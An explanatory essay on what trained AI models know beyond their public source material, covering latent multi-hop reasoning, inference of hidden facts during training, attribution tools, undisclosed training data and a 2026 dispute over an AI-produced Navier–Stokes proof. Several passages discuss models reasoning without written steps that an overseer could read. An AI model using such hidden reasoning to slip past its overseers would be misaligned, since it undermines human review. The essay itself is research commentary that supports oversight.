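Models are most likely to memorize passages that recur often in their training data. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, found signs that models had memorized the Gettysburg Address, which appears on many web pages. They found no such signs for scientific articles, even when they knew the articles were in a model's training data. A model's recall of a fact found in only one article is therefore less trustworthy than it sounds, but such a fact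 is also the easiest for an overseer to check, by looking up the article.

### Undiscovered public knowledge

In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson described "undiscovered public knowledge", conclusions that follow from published work but that nobody has drawn. His example was Raynaud's disease, in which the small blood vessels of the fingers and toes constrict in the cold. One group of articles reported that fish oil changes the blood, such as by making it less viscous. Another reported that patients with Raynaud's can have abnormally viscous blood and that changes like those from fish oil might help them. Together, the two groups suggested that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's. In *Two medical literatures that are logically but not bibliographically connected*, Swanson (1987) compared 25 articles from the first group with 34 from the second and found that citations did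 not reveal the connection.

Researchers at Albany Medical College then gave fish oil to patients in a controlled trial with 32 participants. In a letter about the result, Swanson quoted their conclusion that the supplements may improve tolerance to cold and delay the onset of spasms.

Anyone could have read the 59 articles, but nobody knew in advance which ones to compare. Swanson and Smalheiser (1996), in *Undiscovered Public Knowledge*, point out that the number of possible connections grows much faster than the literature. Medline, the medical database they searched, then held 8 million records, which makes about 32 trillion pairs, or a million years of work at one pair per second. Their software, Arrowsmith, narrowed the search by listing words shared by the titles in two bodies of literature, and an expert then judged which of those words were meaningful.

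By 1996 they had seven examples. In one, eleven indirect connections linked migraine to a lack of magnesium, and more than a dozen research groups later reported low magnesium in migraine patients or benefits from magnesium supplements.

Swanson and Smalheiser don't treat such a chain as proof. A drug can affect a disease in several ways at once, so one connection may suggest benefit and another harm. For example, earlier evidence indicated that the painkiller indomethacin may protect against Alzheimer's disease, but they found an indirect connection suggesting that it could worsen patients' thinking. The published articles implied only that fish oil was worth testing. Whether it works was new information that required a trial.

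### Inferring a hidden fact during training

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models can combine scattered evidence by themselves. They further trained GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, on statements about the distances between cities. One of the cities was Paris, but it appeared in the training examples only under the made-up name City 50337. Its distance from Sydney, about 16,900 kilometres, places it on a circle around Sydney. The distance from a second city leaves at most two possible points, and a third distance usually decides between them.

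The researchers gave the models 5,045 statements about each of five hidden cities. They used only known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away, so that the model couldn't identify a hidden city just from a close neighbour. They also added small errors to the distances to prevent exact matches with figures the model had memorized. When asked which city City 50337 was, what country it was in, or what people eat there, the models gave the right answer clearly more often than a baseline that allowed for lucky guesses. They did so without writing out any reasoning.

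In other tasks, models trained on single coin tosses could report that a coin was biased, and models trained on pairs such as 19 and 6 could state the rule (divide by three and round down). GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task the researchers gave to both. But the results were unreliable, and the model failed entirely on some of the mathematical rules.

Treutlein and colleagues also put up to 200 of the same statements in the prompt of a GPT-3.5 model that had not been trained on them. It essentially failed to identify the cities. This suggests that the trained models had worked out the answer during training and stored it, instead of recalling the distances and doing the geometry when asked. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the model without the training, since the researchers didn't allow it to reason in writing about the statements.

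The researchers were concerned that even if a developer censored the training data by deleting every document that states a dangerous fact, the model could still infer the fact from what remains. An overseer has a related problem, because a search of the training data for "City 50337 is Paris" would find nothing, although the data determine the city's identity.

*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports that models can also use facts from earlier training to explain examples they encounter later. It gives the same interpretation of some earlier experiments in which models learned more from sources that agreed with other training examples than from sources that conflicted with them. This matters for published text because a conclusion often depends on which of two contradictory documents to believe.

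### Predicting the results of experiments

In principle, a model that imitates human writers can learn patterns that none of them noticed. In *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, Cunningham (2023) imagines a model trained on astronomical records that contain an undiscovered cycle. If asked where Venus will be on 16 June, the model may give the same wrong answer as an astronomer of the time. If given the beginning of an observation record for that date, it may complete the record according to the true cycle. A model's weights could therefore encode a regularity even if the model answers, when asked, that there is none. In 2023, Cunningham knew of no clear real example of a language model beating people in this way.

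Luo and colleagues built a test called BrainBench from abstracts that the *Journal of Neuroscience* published in 2023. They wrote a second version of each abstract, with the same background and methods but a different result. For instance, a brain region's activity might decrease instead of increasing. The test-taker had to pick the real abstract, so guessing would score 50%.

The researchers scored models by perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is. For a text of $t$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_t$,

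$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\Big).$$

A perplexity of 2 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. The version with the lower perplexity counted as the model's choice.

On 200 abstracts, the models averaged 81.4% and 171 neuroscientists averaged 63.4%. Counting only answers from people in the top fifth for self-rated expertise on the item raised the human average to 66.2%. Models with 7 billion parameters scored about the same as much larger ones.

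Luo and colleagues found no sign that the models had memorized the real abstracts, and the models did no better on articles from early 2023 than on later ones. The researchers also trained a small model from scratch on neuroscience articles, leaving out preprints and everything in the test, and it still beat the experts. The models did much worse when given only the sentences that differed between the two versions, so they were relying heavily on the description of the study and not just on traces that rewriting may have left in the wording.

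Some of this skill comes from a surprisingly small amount of text. Luo and colleagues gave one model extra training on 1.3 billion tokens from 100 journals, and its score rose by 3%. Reading that text at 250 words a minute would take seven and a half years nonstop, or about 22 years at eight hours a day. A dedicated specialist could read it all in a career, but would hardly remember enough to weigh thousands of noisy findings against one another.

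The models' confidence was some help to an overseer, since the models were right more often when the difference in perplexity was large. An expert's sense of which questions are difficult was much less useful, because the difficulty of items correlated strongly between models (0.75) but only weakly between models and people (0.15).

*Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports a later test in which models trained on reversed scientific text did about as well on BrainBench as models trained on normal text. The result suggests that the models pick up statistical links between methods and findings, and gives little reason to think they follow an argument as a human reader does.

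BrainBench also treats the result in the published abstract as the correct answer, and journals don't publish every result. A model that has learned which findings get published would score well partly for that reason, and not only because it has learned how the brain works. Similarly, AlphaFold predicts the structure most likely to appear in the Protein Data Bank.

Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, ran a similar test on AI research, asking which of two research ideas would do better on a set of benchmarks. A version of GPT-4.1 that they had trained for the task, and that could look up papers, was right 64.4% of the time on ideas about language processing. Human experts were right 48.9% of the time, which is no better than guessing. On unpublished ideas, the system was right 63.6% of the time. Models of the time without the special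 training also did no better than guessing. A large corpus may contain evidence about how experiments turn out, but a model trained on it won't necessarily use that evidence well.

### What is stored and what the model works out

A model performs a fixed amount of computation for each token. If it has to answer immediately, it must retrieve and combine all the facts it needs in one pass. Writing out its reasoning first lets each pass build on results it has already written.

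In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) separated the two cases with invented facts. A model might learn from one set of examples that Russ is married to Hay, and from another that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The researchers then asked where Russ's spouse was born. They used 693 such chains and rephrased each question 30 times. For 450 of the chains, the training data also included the combined question, so that the models could learn how to join two facts. The researchers tested the models on the other 243.

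All four models, including GPT-4o, could recall the separate facts, and they usually answered the combined question correctly if they reasoned in writing. Without written reasoning, they did no better than chance. The order in which a network stores the facts doesn't seem to fully explain this failure. Information moves through the layers in one direction, so if a network stores the birthplace in earlier layers than the marriage, it identifies the spouse only after those earlier layers have run. But about half the pairs of facts would be in the right order by chance, and the models should have been able to combine those. Forcing the network to store the facts in the right order didn't help either.

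The models succeeded when both facts appeared in the same training document. They also often succeeded when one fact was real and came from their original training. For example, after learning that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python, a model could often name the creator of Kevin's favourite language. Balesni and colleagues therefore warn against treating the failures as a basic limit.

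Newer models do better on chains of real facts. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* tests them with questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died. He died at 86, so the answer is radon. Answering immediately, Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of two-step questions and 34% of three-step questions right. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 got 31% and 7%. These are 2025 models, so the figures show a trend and not the current limit. As models improve at this, they can do more of their reasoning without writing steps that an overseer could read.

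### The mathematical results of 2026

A theorem follows from a short list of axioms, much as the value of a chess position follows from the rules. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that within a few months in 2026, AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of open problems that mathematicians had failed to solve. One was the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how the prime numbers are spread out. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved it in November with the company's internal models.

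The papers on 372 open problems that OpenAI released on 6 October drew on both stored knowledge and fresh computation. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, estimate very roughly that a typical result took between 1 and 20 million tokens of work. A person would need about 1,000 hours to read 20 million tokens, so these proofs were not simply recalled. But 20 million tokens is less than a 700,000th of a 15-trillion-token training collection. OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to get the 372 results. Even if each failed attempt used as many tokens as a success, the total per result would be about eleven times higher, still a tiny fraction of the training collection.

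The contribution of earlier work is clearest when mathematicians recognise it. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes a favourite technique of his that replaces a geometric space with an object from a different branch of mathematics. He had used it in a paper with Sabine Braun, and Hannah Alpert had extended it. The technique and both papers appeared in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that he considers almost completely unrelated. The papers and problems were public, but no one had connected them. Swanson had found the same situation in medicine, but in this case the model could also complete the argument.

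One of the strongest October results, a step towards the Riemann hypothesis, has a similar history. Its main contribution, according to the 199-page paper, is to make two existing methods compatible. The proof took more than the standard amount of computation.

Outsiders usually cannot tell how much of a proof a model recalled, adapted or invented. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI published the prompts and a condensed summary of the model's attempts for only ten of the results. An overseer can often confirm that a theorem is true without this history, because many of the proofs are in a form that a computer can check. A forecast about an experiment has no such proof, so its origin matters more.

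### Tracing an answer to its sources

OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, searches for word-for-word matches between a model's answer and its training data. It works on the institute's OLMo models because their training data, about 4.6 trillion tokens for the largest, are public. The tool finds the longest stretches of the answer that also occur in the data, keeps the most distinctive ones, and shows documents that contain them. This takes only seconds because every search reuses an index computed once in advance, which lists every position in the data in the alphabetical order of the text that follows. The program finds a phrase by repeatedly halving this list, which takes about 42 halvings for 4.6 trillion entries.

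This works best for a fact that some document states, because the overseer can read the fact in context and judge whether the page is reliable. But a match doesn't prove that the model learned the fact from that page, since it might have produced the same words without it. The model may also have paraphrased a source, so it didn't necessarily make up a statement that has no match. For an answer about City 50337, the tool could at best find some of the statements about distances, and the overseer would still have to do the geometry.

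Influence functions address a different question: how would the model's behaviour change if a particular piece of text had been missing from training? Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, give the standard formula. Let $\hat\theta$ be the trained weights, $N$ the number of training sentences, and $f$ a measure of the behaviour. Then removing sentence $i$ changes $f$ by approximately

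$$f(\hat\theta_{-i}) - f(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{1}{N}\, q^{\top} H^{-1} g_i.$$

Here $g_i$ describes how the error on sentence $i$ changes with the weights, $q$ describes how the behaviour changes with the weights, and $H$ describes the curvature of the average training error.

For example, suppose a model's only weight is fitted to 100 numbers by minimizing half the average squared error, so that it equals their average, which is 5. One of the numbers is 9, and the behaviour of interest is the weight itself. Then $q = 1$, $H = 1$ and $g_i = 5 - 9 = -4$, so the formula predicts that removing the 9 will change the weight by −0.04. The actual change is −0.0404.

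The approximation is much less reliable for a neural network, because its error doesn't form a simple bowl with a single lowest point. Dai and colleagues explain that the formula here measures how the trained model would respond if a sentence counted for slightly more or less, which differs from the effect of retraining without it. They also had to approximate the calculation, because $H$ would have about 4.5 million billion entries even for their models, which have only 67 million weights.

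They checked the method by retraining. Their models learned from about 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences and were tested on whether they preferred grammatical sentences, such as "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves" over the same sentence ending in "herself". For each of 15 points of grammar, they set aside the sentences that directly illustrate it, picked the 60,000 most influential of the rest, and trained new models without those 60,000. Accuracy typically fell about 12 percentage points further than when they removed a similar random set. The influential sentences were also specific to each point of grammar, since removing those chosen for a different point typically lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points.

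*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis et al., 2025) applied influence functions to models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer. For mathematical questions, they usually didn't, but many showed how to do the same kind of calculation. An overseer could use this difference to judge whether a model probably retrieved an answer or worked it out by a general method.

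An overseer with a correct trace for a regularity would still have most of the work to do. The 60,000 sentences for a single point of grammar, at 25 words each, would take 100 hours to read. None of them directly illustrates the rule, so the overseer would also have to work out what they have in common.

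## What trained models contain that was never public

OLMoTrace can connect an answer to its sources because the Allen Institute publishes the text it trains its models on. Most developers don't publish their training data, and some of it was never public. Anthropic's system card for Claude 4 (2025) lists several sources of training data, of which an overseer can look up only the public web pages. The others are private data from other companies, material from labelling services and paid contractors, conversations that users agreed to share, and data that Anthropic generated itself.

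A nonpublic ingredient is anything that shaped a model and that an outsider could not obtain. Some of these ingredients add information about the world, while others only change how the model behaves. Let $D$ be the public source material, $N$ a nonpublic ingredient and $W$ a fact about the world. The ingredient adds information about the fact if

$$I(N;W \mid D) > 0,$$

meaning that someone who already has $D$ and can compute without limit would still, on average, become less uncertain about $W$ by receiving $N$. An unpublished measurement usually meets this condition. The output of public code on public data never does, because anyone could run the code.

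The size of an ingredient limits how much it can add. For weights $M$ and a training procedure $A$, the earlier bound on what the weights contain gains one term:

$$K(M \mid D) \le K(N \mid D) + K(A) + c.$$

A megabyte of private data can add at most a megabyte to the weights' information content. Even a small amount can still matter a great deal, since one sentence can report that a drug failed its trial.

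### Free to read, for sale or gone

"Public" has several meanings. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* restricts the term to what is freely and openly accessible on the internet. A newspaper behind a paywall is not public by that definition, although anyone can subscribe.

Books are a similar case. Anthropic bought printed books in bulk and scanned them, according to a 2025 ruling by a US federal judge. An overseer with enough money could do the same. Anthropic had also downloaded millions of books from pirate libraries, and it later agreed to pay $1.5 billion over roughly 500,000 of them, or about $3,000 per book. At 100,000 words each, 500,000 books would come to about 67 billion tokens, less than half a percent of the text Meta used for Llama 3.

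Other material was once online and has since disappeared. Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books, was free to download until its host removed it in 2023 after a complaint from a Danish anti-piracy group. Models trained on it still exist. Other pages are still online but closed to AI developers' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) found that more than a quarter of the most important and actively maintained sources in C4, a widely used collection of web text, had barred these crawlers, mostly within a single year. An overseer can still read those pages one by one, but a second developer who respects the restrictions can't collect them.

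### Licensed text and private datasets

Developers often pay for text that anyone can read. Reddit, whose forums are mostly open, reported in its 2024 stock-market filing that it had signed data licences worth $203 million over two to three years. The buyers get legal permission and a convenient feed. The same year, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that its owner, News Corp, could receive more than $250 million over five years for licensing its articles to OpenAI. Most of those articles are available to any subscriber.

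In its *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content*, OpenAI says it doesn't pursue partnerships solely to get publicly available data. It also reports using private third-party datasets of text, images, video and audio, but doesn't name them or give their sizes. These datasets could easily contain unpublished facts, though an outsider can't tell which facts or even which subjects they concern.

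### Users' conversations

OpenAI may train on what individuals type into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex unless they opt out, as it explains in *How your data is used to improve model performance*. It does not train on business customers' data by default, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

The potential supply is enormous. Chatterji and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, counted about 18 billion messages a week by the middle of 2025. At only 20 tokens per message, a year of these would come to

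$$18 \times 10^9 \times 52 \times 20 \approx 19 \text{ trillion tokens},$$

more than the whole training text of Llama 3. OpenAI doesn't publish how much of this it uses.

Most user messages probably contain little new information about the world, because people ask about things already well documented. Their complaints and corrections mainly show what kind of answer they want. But some users paste in a draft proof, the results of a failed experiment or a company's code, which may not be recorded anywhere else.

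### Paid answers and ratings

After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further on answers that people have written or rated. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes an early version of this at OpenAI. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers to some 13,000 prompts and ranked competing answers to about 33,000. People preferred the answers of a model trained this way with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

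The small model had learned to do what the user asked, but it hadn't learned more about the world than GPT-3. The ratings contain very little information. Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons between two answers for Llama 2, its 2023 model. If each one records only which answer was better, they hold at most 1.4 million bits, or about 180 kilobytes, not counting the prompts.

Experts can supply unpublished knowledge as well as preferences. Mercor, a company that recruits doctors, lawyers and other professionals to train models, said in 2025 that it was paying them over $1.5 million a day, at an average of about $85 an hour, which works out to more than 17,000 hours of work a day. A surgeon who corrects an answer may just be repeating a textbook, but the correction adds information about the world if it passes on something that surgeons know from practice and never write down.

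### Tests, simulators and laboratories

Models also learn from automatic feedback, such as the results of unit tests, which are small programs that check whether other code gives the right output. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1-Zero (2025) almost entirely on whether its code passed such tests and whether its final answers to mathematics problems were correct. The model's score on a hard American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to over 70%.

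The answer to a mathematics problem follows from the problem, so this feedback adds no information in the sense defined above. It helps the model reach conclusions that its source material already implied, much as self-play did for AlphaZero. A simulator built from published equations adds no information either. But an environment that imitates a company's internal software may include unpublished facts, such as how its staff settle disputed refunds. Developers spend heavily on these environments. *The Information* reported in 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them within a year.

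Unpublished laboratory results add information to a trained model. In 2025, AbbVie, Johnson & Johnson and several other drug companies agreed to train OpenFold3, an open-source program similar to AlphaFold 3, on structures they had never published. Each company's data stay on its own computers, so its partners don't see them. The companies have several thousand structures that show how proteins bind small molecules. The Protein Data Bank's American office assumes that replacing a structure costs $100,000, which would put the cost of replacing 5,000 structures at $500 million. The real cost is probably much lower, because measuring a protein again with a different molecule is far easier than measuring it the first time.

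### Training methods and random seeds

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) gave no details of the model's size, training compute, data or training method, citing competition and safety. An unpublished method can greatly reduce the compute needed to learn facts about chemistry or history, though it adds no such facts itself. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. By that estimate, a developer whose methods are sixteen months ahead needs about a quarter of its rivals' compute to reach the same performance.

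A random seed is smaller still, often just 64 bits. It fixes the network's starting weights and the order of the training examples. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2020), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another, changing only the seed. On an ordinary test, the copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first doesn't imply the second, they scored between 0% and 66%.

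The random seed only affects which of several rules, all consistent with the training data, the network learns; it contains no information about doctors or lawyers. An overseer who repeated the training with a different seed could therefore get a model that passes the same tests but fails elsewhere. Weights can also contain a secret that studying the training data would not reveal.

### What developers disclose

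The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the form they must use, which it describes as a "common minimal baseline". The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and models already on the market by then have until August 2027. The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce the duty since August 2026.

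On the six-page form, developers tick boxes to show whether they used public datasets, licensed data, other private data, web pages they collected themselves, users' data or synthetic data. They report the amount of text as under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. Those that collect web pages must also list the sites that supplied the most data, as the law firm Pinsent Masons explains. They don't have to state what share came from each kind of source.

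By 12 January 2026, an exhaustive search by Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026) had found only five of the training-data summaries that the EU AI Act requires. Maynard's later *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* compared summaries for eleven models from seven developers. OpenAI and Meta reported training on users' data. The developers of three open models, Switzerland's Apertus, Poland's Bielik and Hugging Face's SmolLM3, reported using neither users' data nor commercially licensed data.

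Maynard also found that the size bands were no longer informative. SmolLM3, with 3 billion parameters, falls in the same top band as GPT-5.5, and so would a model trained on 50 trillion tokens. There is no official list of summaries, and nobody audits them, so the only evidence for a "no" answer is the developer's word.

A longer form would not help much if developers filled it in as vaguely as some do now. OpenAI described its private third-party datasets in the same general terms for GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a website that grades the summaries, gives OpenAI's for GPT-5.5 a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Microsoft's for Phi-4 a D and an F. The site was still evaluating 16 others, including Anthropic's for Claude Opus 5.5.

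Voluntary disclosure seems to have declined. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. The average was 40, down from 58 the year before. IBM came first, and xAI and Midjourney came last. The comparison exaggerates the decline, though, because the researchers changed the indicators and made several stricter, as Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) notes. The group of companies changed too.

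### How much the nonpublic ingredients matter

Models trained on open data give some idea of how much a developer can achieve without private material. The Allen Institute trained Olmo 3 (2025), which has 32 billion parameters, on about 6 trillion tokens of text that it then released. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on six times as much text, which it keeps private. In the institute's own tests, Olmo 3 and the Qwen3 model of the same size scored about the same on a standard set of math problems (96% and 95%), but Olmo 3 was clearly behind on graduate-level science questions (58% against 67%).

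This pattern would fit if mathematics depends mostly on computation and science questions depend more on how much a model has read. But Qwen3 was trained on more text of every kind, public and private, so private data alone can't explain the gap. Olmo 3's later training also used answers from Qwen models. Anyone can download those answers, but not the data the Qwen models were trained on. Through distillation, a model trained on open data can therefore benefit indirectly from another developer's nonpublic data.

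In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan and colleagues (2025) ran a better-controlled comparison, training 1.5-billion-parameter models on web text with and without the sites that bar AI crawlers. Leaving those sites out made almost no difference to general knowledge, probably because other sites contain the same facts. But performance on biomedical questions fell when the missing sites included major scientific publishers, whose specialised facts may not appear anywhere else.

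Neither comparison settles the question for the strongest commercial models. Their developers have more compute, more private data and more unpublished methods than the makers of open models. The difference in performance reflects all three, and no one outside the companies can separate their effects.

### The Navier–Stokes dispute

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million for settling whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in finite time. OpenAI's AI agents proved that it can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The proof-checking language Lean confirmed the argument, but this check doesn't show where the ideas came from.

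According to Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had spent almost a year on a closely related problem, using Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex. On 15 August they found a breakdown, also with a smooth outside force, in the Euler equations, which leave out the fluid's viscosity. Buckmaster says they had been putting all their drafts into Codex.

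OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says the company began work on 1 September, after hearing a rumour that two of the Clay Institute's prize problems had been solved. About 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the first ones started. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* reports that Buckmaster heard on 3 September that OpenAI had learned of the pair's progress and taken up the same method. The method came from Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, and Buckmaster knew of almost nobody else working on it. He later said that he didn't know whether OpenAI had used his data and that he was not accusing anyone.

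Earlier work could have reached OpenAI's agents in four ways, the first of which is the published literature. The agents could read a stored copy of the internet, so they could have found whatever Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had published of the method. The Clay Institute's statement of the problem, public since 2000, also allows a smooth outside force in the versions where the task is to prove a breakdown, and OpenAI says it gave those versions to some groups of agents. The use of a force is therefore weak evidence of copying, although the problem statement doesn't explain why the agents used one in the particular way they did.

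The second is the rumour, which OpenAI acknowledges. It was inaccurate, since the pair had solved the forced Euler problem and not Navier–Stokes. It contained no mathematics, but it suggested that problems of this kind could now be solved. Those few bits of nonpublic information helped OpenAI decide where to direct its computation. Live Science reports that, according to OpenAI representatives, a similar effort would have cost a customer $15 million.

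The third is direct access to the pair's files. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the work before its release. It also says that its proofs differ significantly from the pair's, and that its agents' Euler result was for the case with no outside force.

Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on the Codex sessions, and says he got no answer. OpenAI first wrote that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it couldn't rule this out. A day later, it told the *New York Times* that Buckmaster's Codex prompts over the previous two months could not have influenced the system in any way, including through training, according to a statement quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*.

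The two months before the statement include the breakthrough of 15 August but not the earlier part of the project. The dates don't settle the matter. OpenAI began training the model on 28 August, was still training it while the agents worked, and switched them to a newer version partway through. Checking the denial would require examining the training data, which only OpenAI can do. Buckmaster has called for an independent investigation.

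Another mathematician, Andreas Thom of Dresden, raised the same question about a different OpenAI proof. He and a colleague had spent months discussing related problems with ChatGPT, according to Notebookcheck. Thom asked whether those conversations had become training data and whether the system could look them up while working on the proof. An OpenAI researcher replied in one line that this had not happened. Thom argues the reply dealt only with direct access.

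OpenAI published its October results with some details of how it obtained them, such as compute estimates, which it lists in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. These details are about the work done after each question was asked and don't show whether any user's unpublished work was used in training.

Researchers can reduce the risk by using accounts that keep their work out of training. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, for example, offers workspaces whose data the company doesn't train on by default. Such an account wouldn't have stopped the rumour. The mathematician Terence Tao warned after the announcement that researchers may now have reason to stop sharing promising ideas. If they do, less of the material behind future proofs will be public.

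## Does the overseer lack information or computation?

If a model owes part of its knowledge to users' drafts or unpublished experiments, an overseer can't recover that part by thinking harder. For the rest, a short argument concludes that the overseer is missing only computation:

1. A known procedure computed the model from the source material.
2. The overseer has the source material, or could get it.
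3. Anyone who has the source material and the procedure already has all the information in the model.
4. Therefore the overseer lacks only computation.

The argument is valid, and the data processing inequality supports the claim that the material and the procedure contain everything in the model. Someone who rejects the conclusion for a particular model therefore has to show that some of the material or the procedure is secret or unavailable to the overseer.

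"Could get" should mean only that the overseer could obtain a copy of the records. On a broader reading, an overseer could also "get" the Protein Data Bank by measuring every structure again for roughly $12 billion, and that laboratory work would wrongly count as computation.

The argument also concerns what the model contains, which may be false. An overseer who repeated the training exactly would get the same answers, including the wrong ones. To judge an answer, the overseer needs to know what the source material supports. *Towards formalizing universality*, by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, illustrates the difference between reproducing an answer and judging it with two programs. One has a result written into it, and the other does a lot of work to estimate the same quantity. Even if their outputs are identical, a sensible observer may trust only the program that did the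 work.

### Fixing the source material

One objection is that everything can be derived from something. In a deterministic universe, the laws of physics and a complete description of some past moment would imply the result of next year's drug trials and the contents of every private file. On that view nobody lacks information, and the argument's conclusion is true of every model, so the overseer learns nothing from it.

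Nobody has such a description, but the objection shows that calling something derivable is meaningless until someone specifies the source material. A very narrow definition is also a problem. If the source material includes only what the overseer has already read, then almost everything the model learned in training counts as missing information, including anything on the next page of a document the overseer is reading.

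The most useful choice is the part of the training data that outsiders can obtain, as it stood on a given date. The date matters because the record keeps growing. In 1986 nobody could have derived the result of the Albany fish oil trial from the literature, but anyone could look it up once the researchers published it.

### Two tests

For a fixed body of source material, two thought experiments distinguish a lack of information from a lack of computation. The first gives the overseer unlimited computation but no new material, and the second gives the overseer the source material but no extra computation.

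Let $E$ be the material the overseer already has and $c$ the computation available. Let $V(E,c)$ be the largest share of some fixed set of questions that the overseer could then answer correctly, and $V_M$ the share that the model answers correctly. The gap is $V_M - V(E,c)$. If $S$ is the source material, the tests ask whether

$$V(E,\infty) \ge V_M \qquad \text{and whether} \qquad V(E \cup S,\, c) \ge V_M.$$

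If $S$ is complete and the training procedure is known, an overseer given both the information and the computation could retrain the model and copy its answers, so the gap must close. If the gap stays open after the overseer has both, something nonpublic shaped the model.

Sometimes an overseer needs only more information or more computation, and either will do. For a small protein whose structure is in the Protein Data Bank, an overseer could either look the structure up or simulate the folding. In other cases the overseer needs both. To find a regularity spread over millions of articles, for example, an overseer needs the articles and more computing power than a laptop has.

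The table applies the tests to an overseer who knows the rules of chess and textbook physics and owns an ordinary computer.

| System | Source material | Unlimited computation alone | Source material alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endgame tablebase | Rules of chess | Closes the gap exactly | Changes nothing, since the overseer has the rules |
| AlphaZero | Rules of chess | Closes the gap and finds better moves than AlphaZero's | Changes nothing |
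| Chess network trained on Stockfish's labels | Rules, human games, Stockfish | Closes the gap in playing strength | Closes it for a single position, because Stockfish can analyse it in seconds |
| AlphaFold 2 | Measured structures, protein sequences | Closes the gap where physics and the sequence determine the shape | Closes it for proteins that laboratories have measured |
| Language model trained on public text | The text | Closes the gap in mathematics and logic | Closes it for facts that a document states |
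| Language model trained partly on private data | The public part of the text | Same as for public text | Same as for public text, and private facts stay out of reach even with both |

Computation alone can replace less of AlphaFold 2 than of a tablebase, and still less of a language model. A tablebase contains only consequences of the game's rules. With AlphaFold 2, even unlimited computation would not let the overseer work out which partner molecules and conditions biologists chose when they measured similar proteins. A language model contains facts such as the date of a treaty, which the overseer could not calculate from physics textbooks.

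The chess network trained on Stockfish's labels doesn't quite fit the trend. Its source material includes a working chess engine, which contains the results of much computation, so an overseer who downloads the engine hardly needs to calculate anything. A worked proof in a language model's training text also contains finished computation. Giving someone the source material can therefore give them computation as well as information, so the second test measures information alone only if the material is raw.

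Whether the overseer lacks information or computation also depends on the question it is trying to answer. An overseer with unlimited computation needs only the rules of chess to find a better move than AlphaZero's. To predict which mistake AlphaZero will make in a given position, it also needs facts about AlphaZero itself, namely the network layout, the training settings and the random seed.

### Holding, reading, inferring and generalizing

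"The overseer has the data" can describe several very different situations, and the remedy depends on which one it is.

An overseer may not have the data, as with drug companies' unpublished protein structures. The only remedies are to get a copy or repeat the measurements.

An overseer may have the training data without having read it. A copy of Llama 3's training text would fit on a few hard drives, but a person would need 86,000 years to read it. In Shannon's sense, the owner of that copy already has all the information in it. If the overseer knows which phrase to look for, an index like OLMoTrace's replaces most of the reading.

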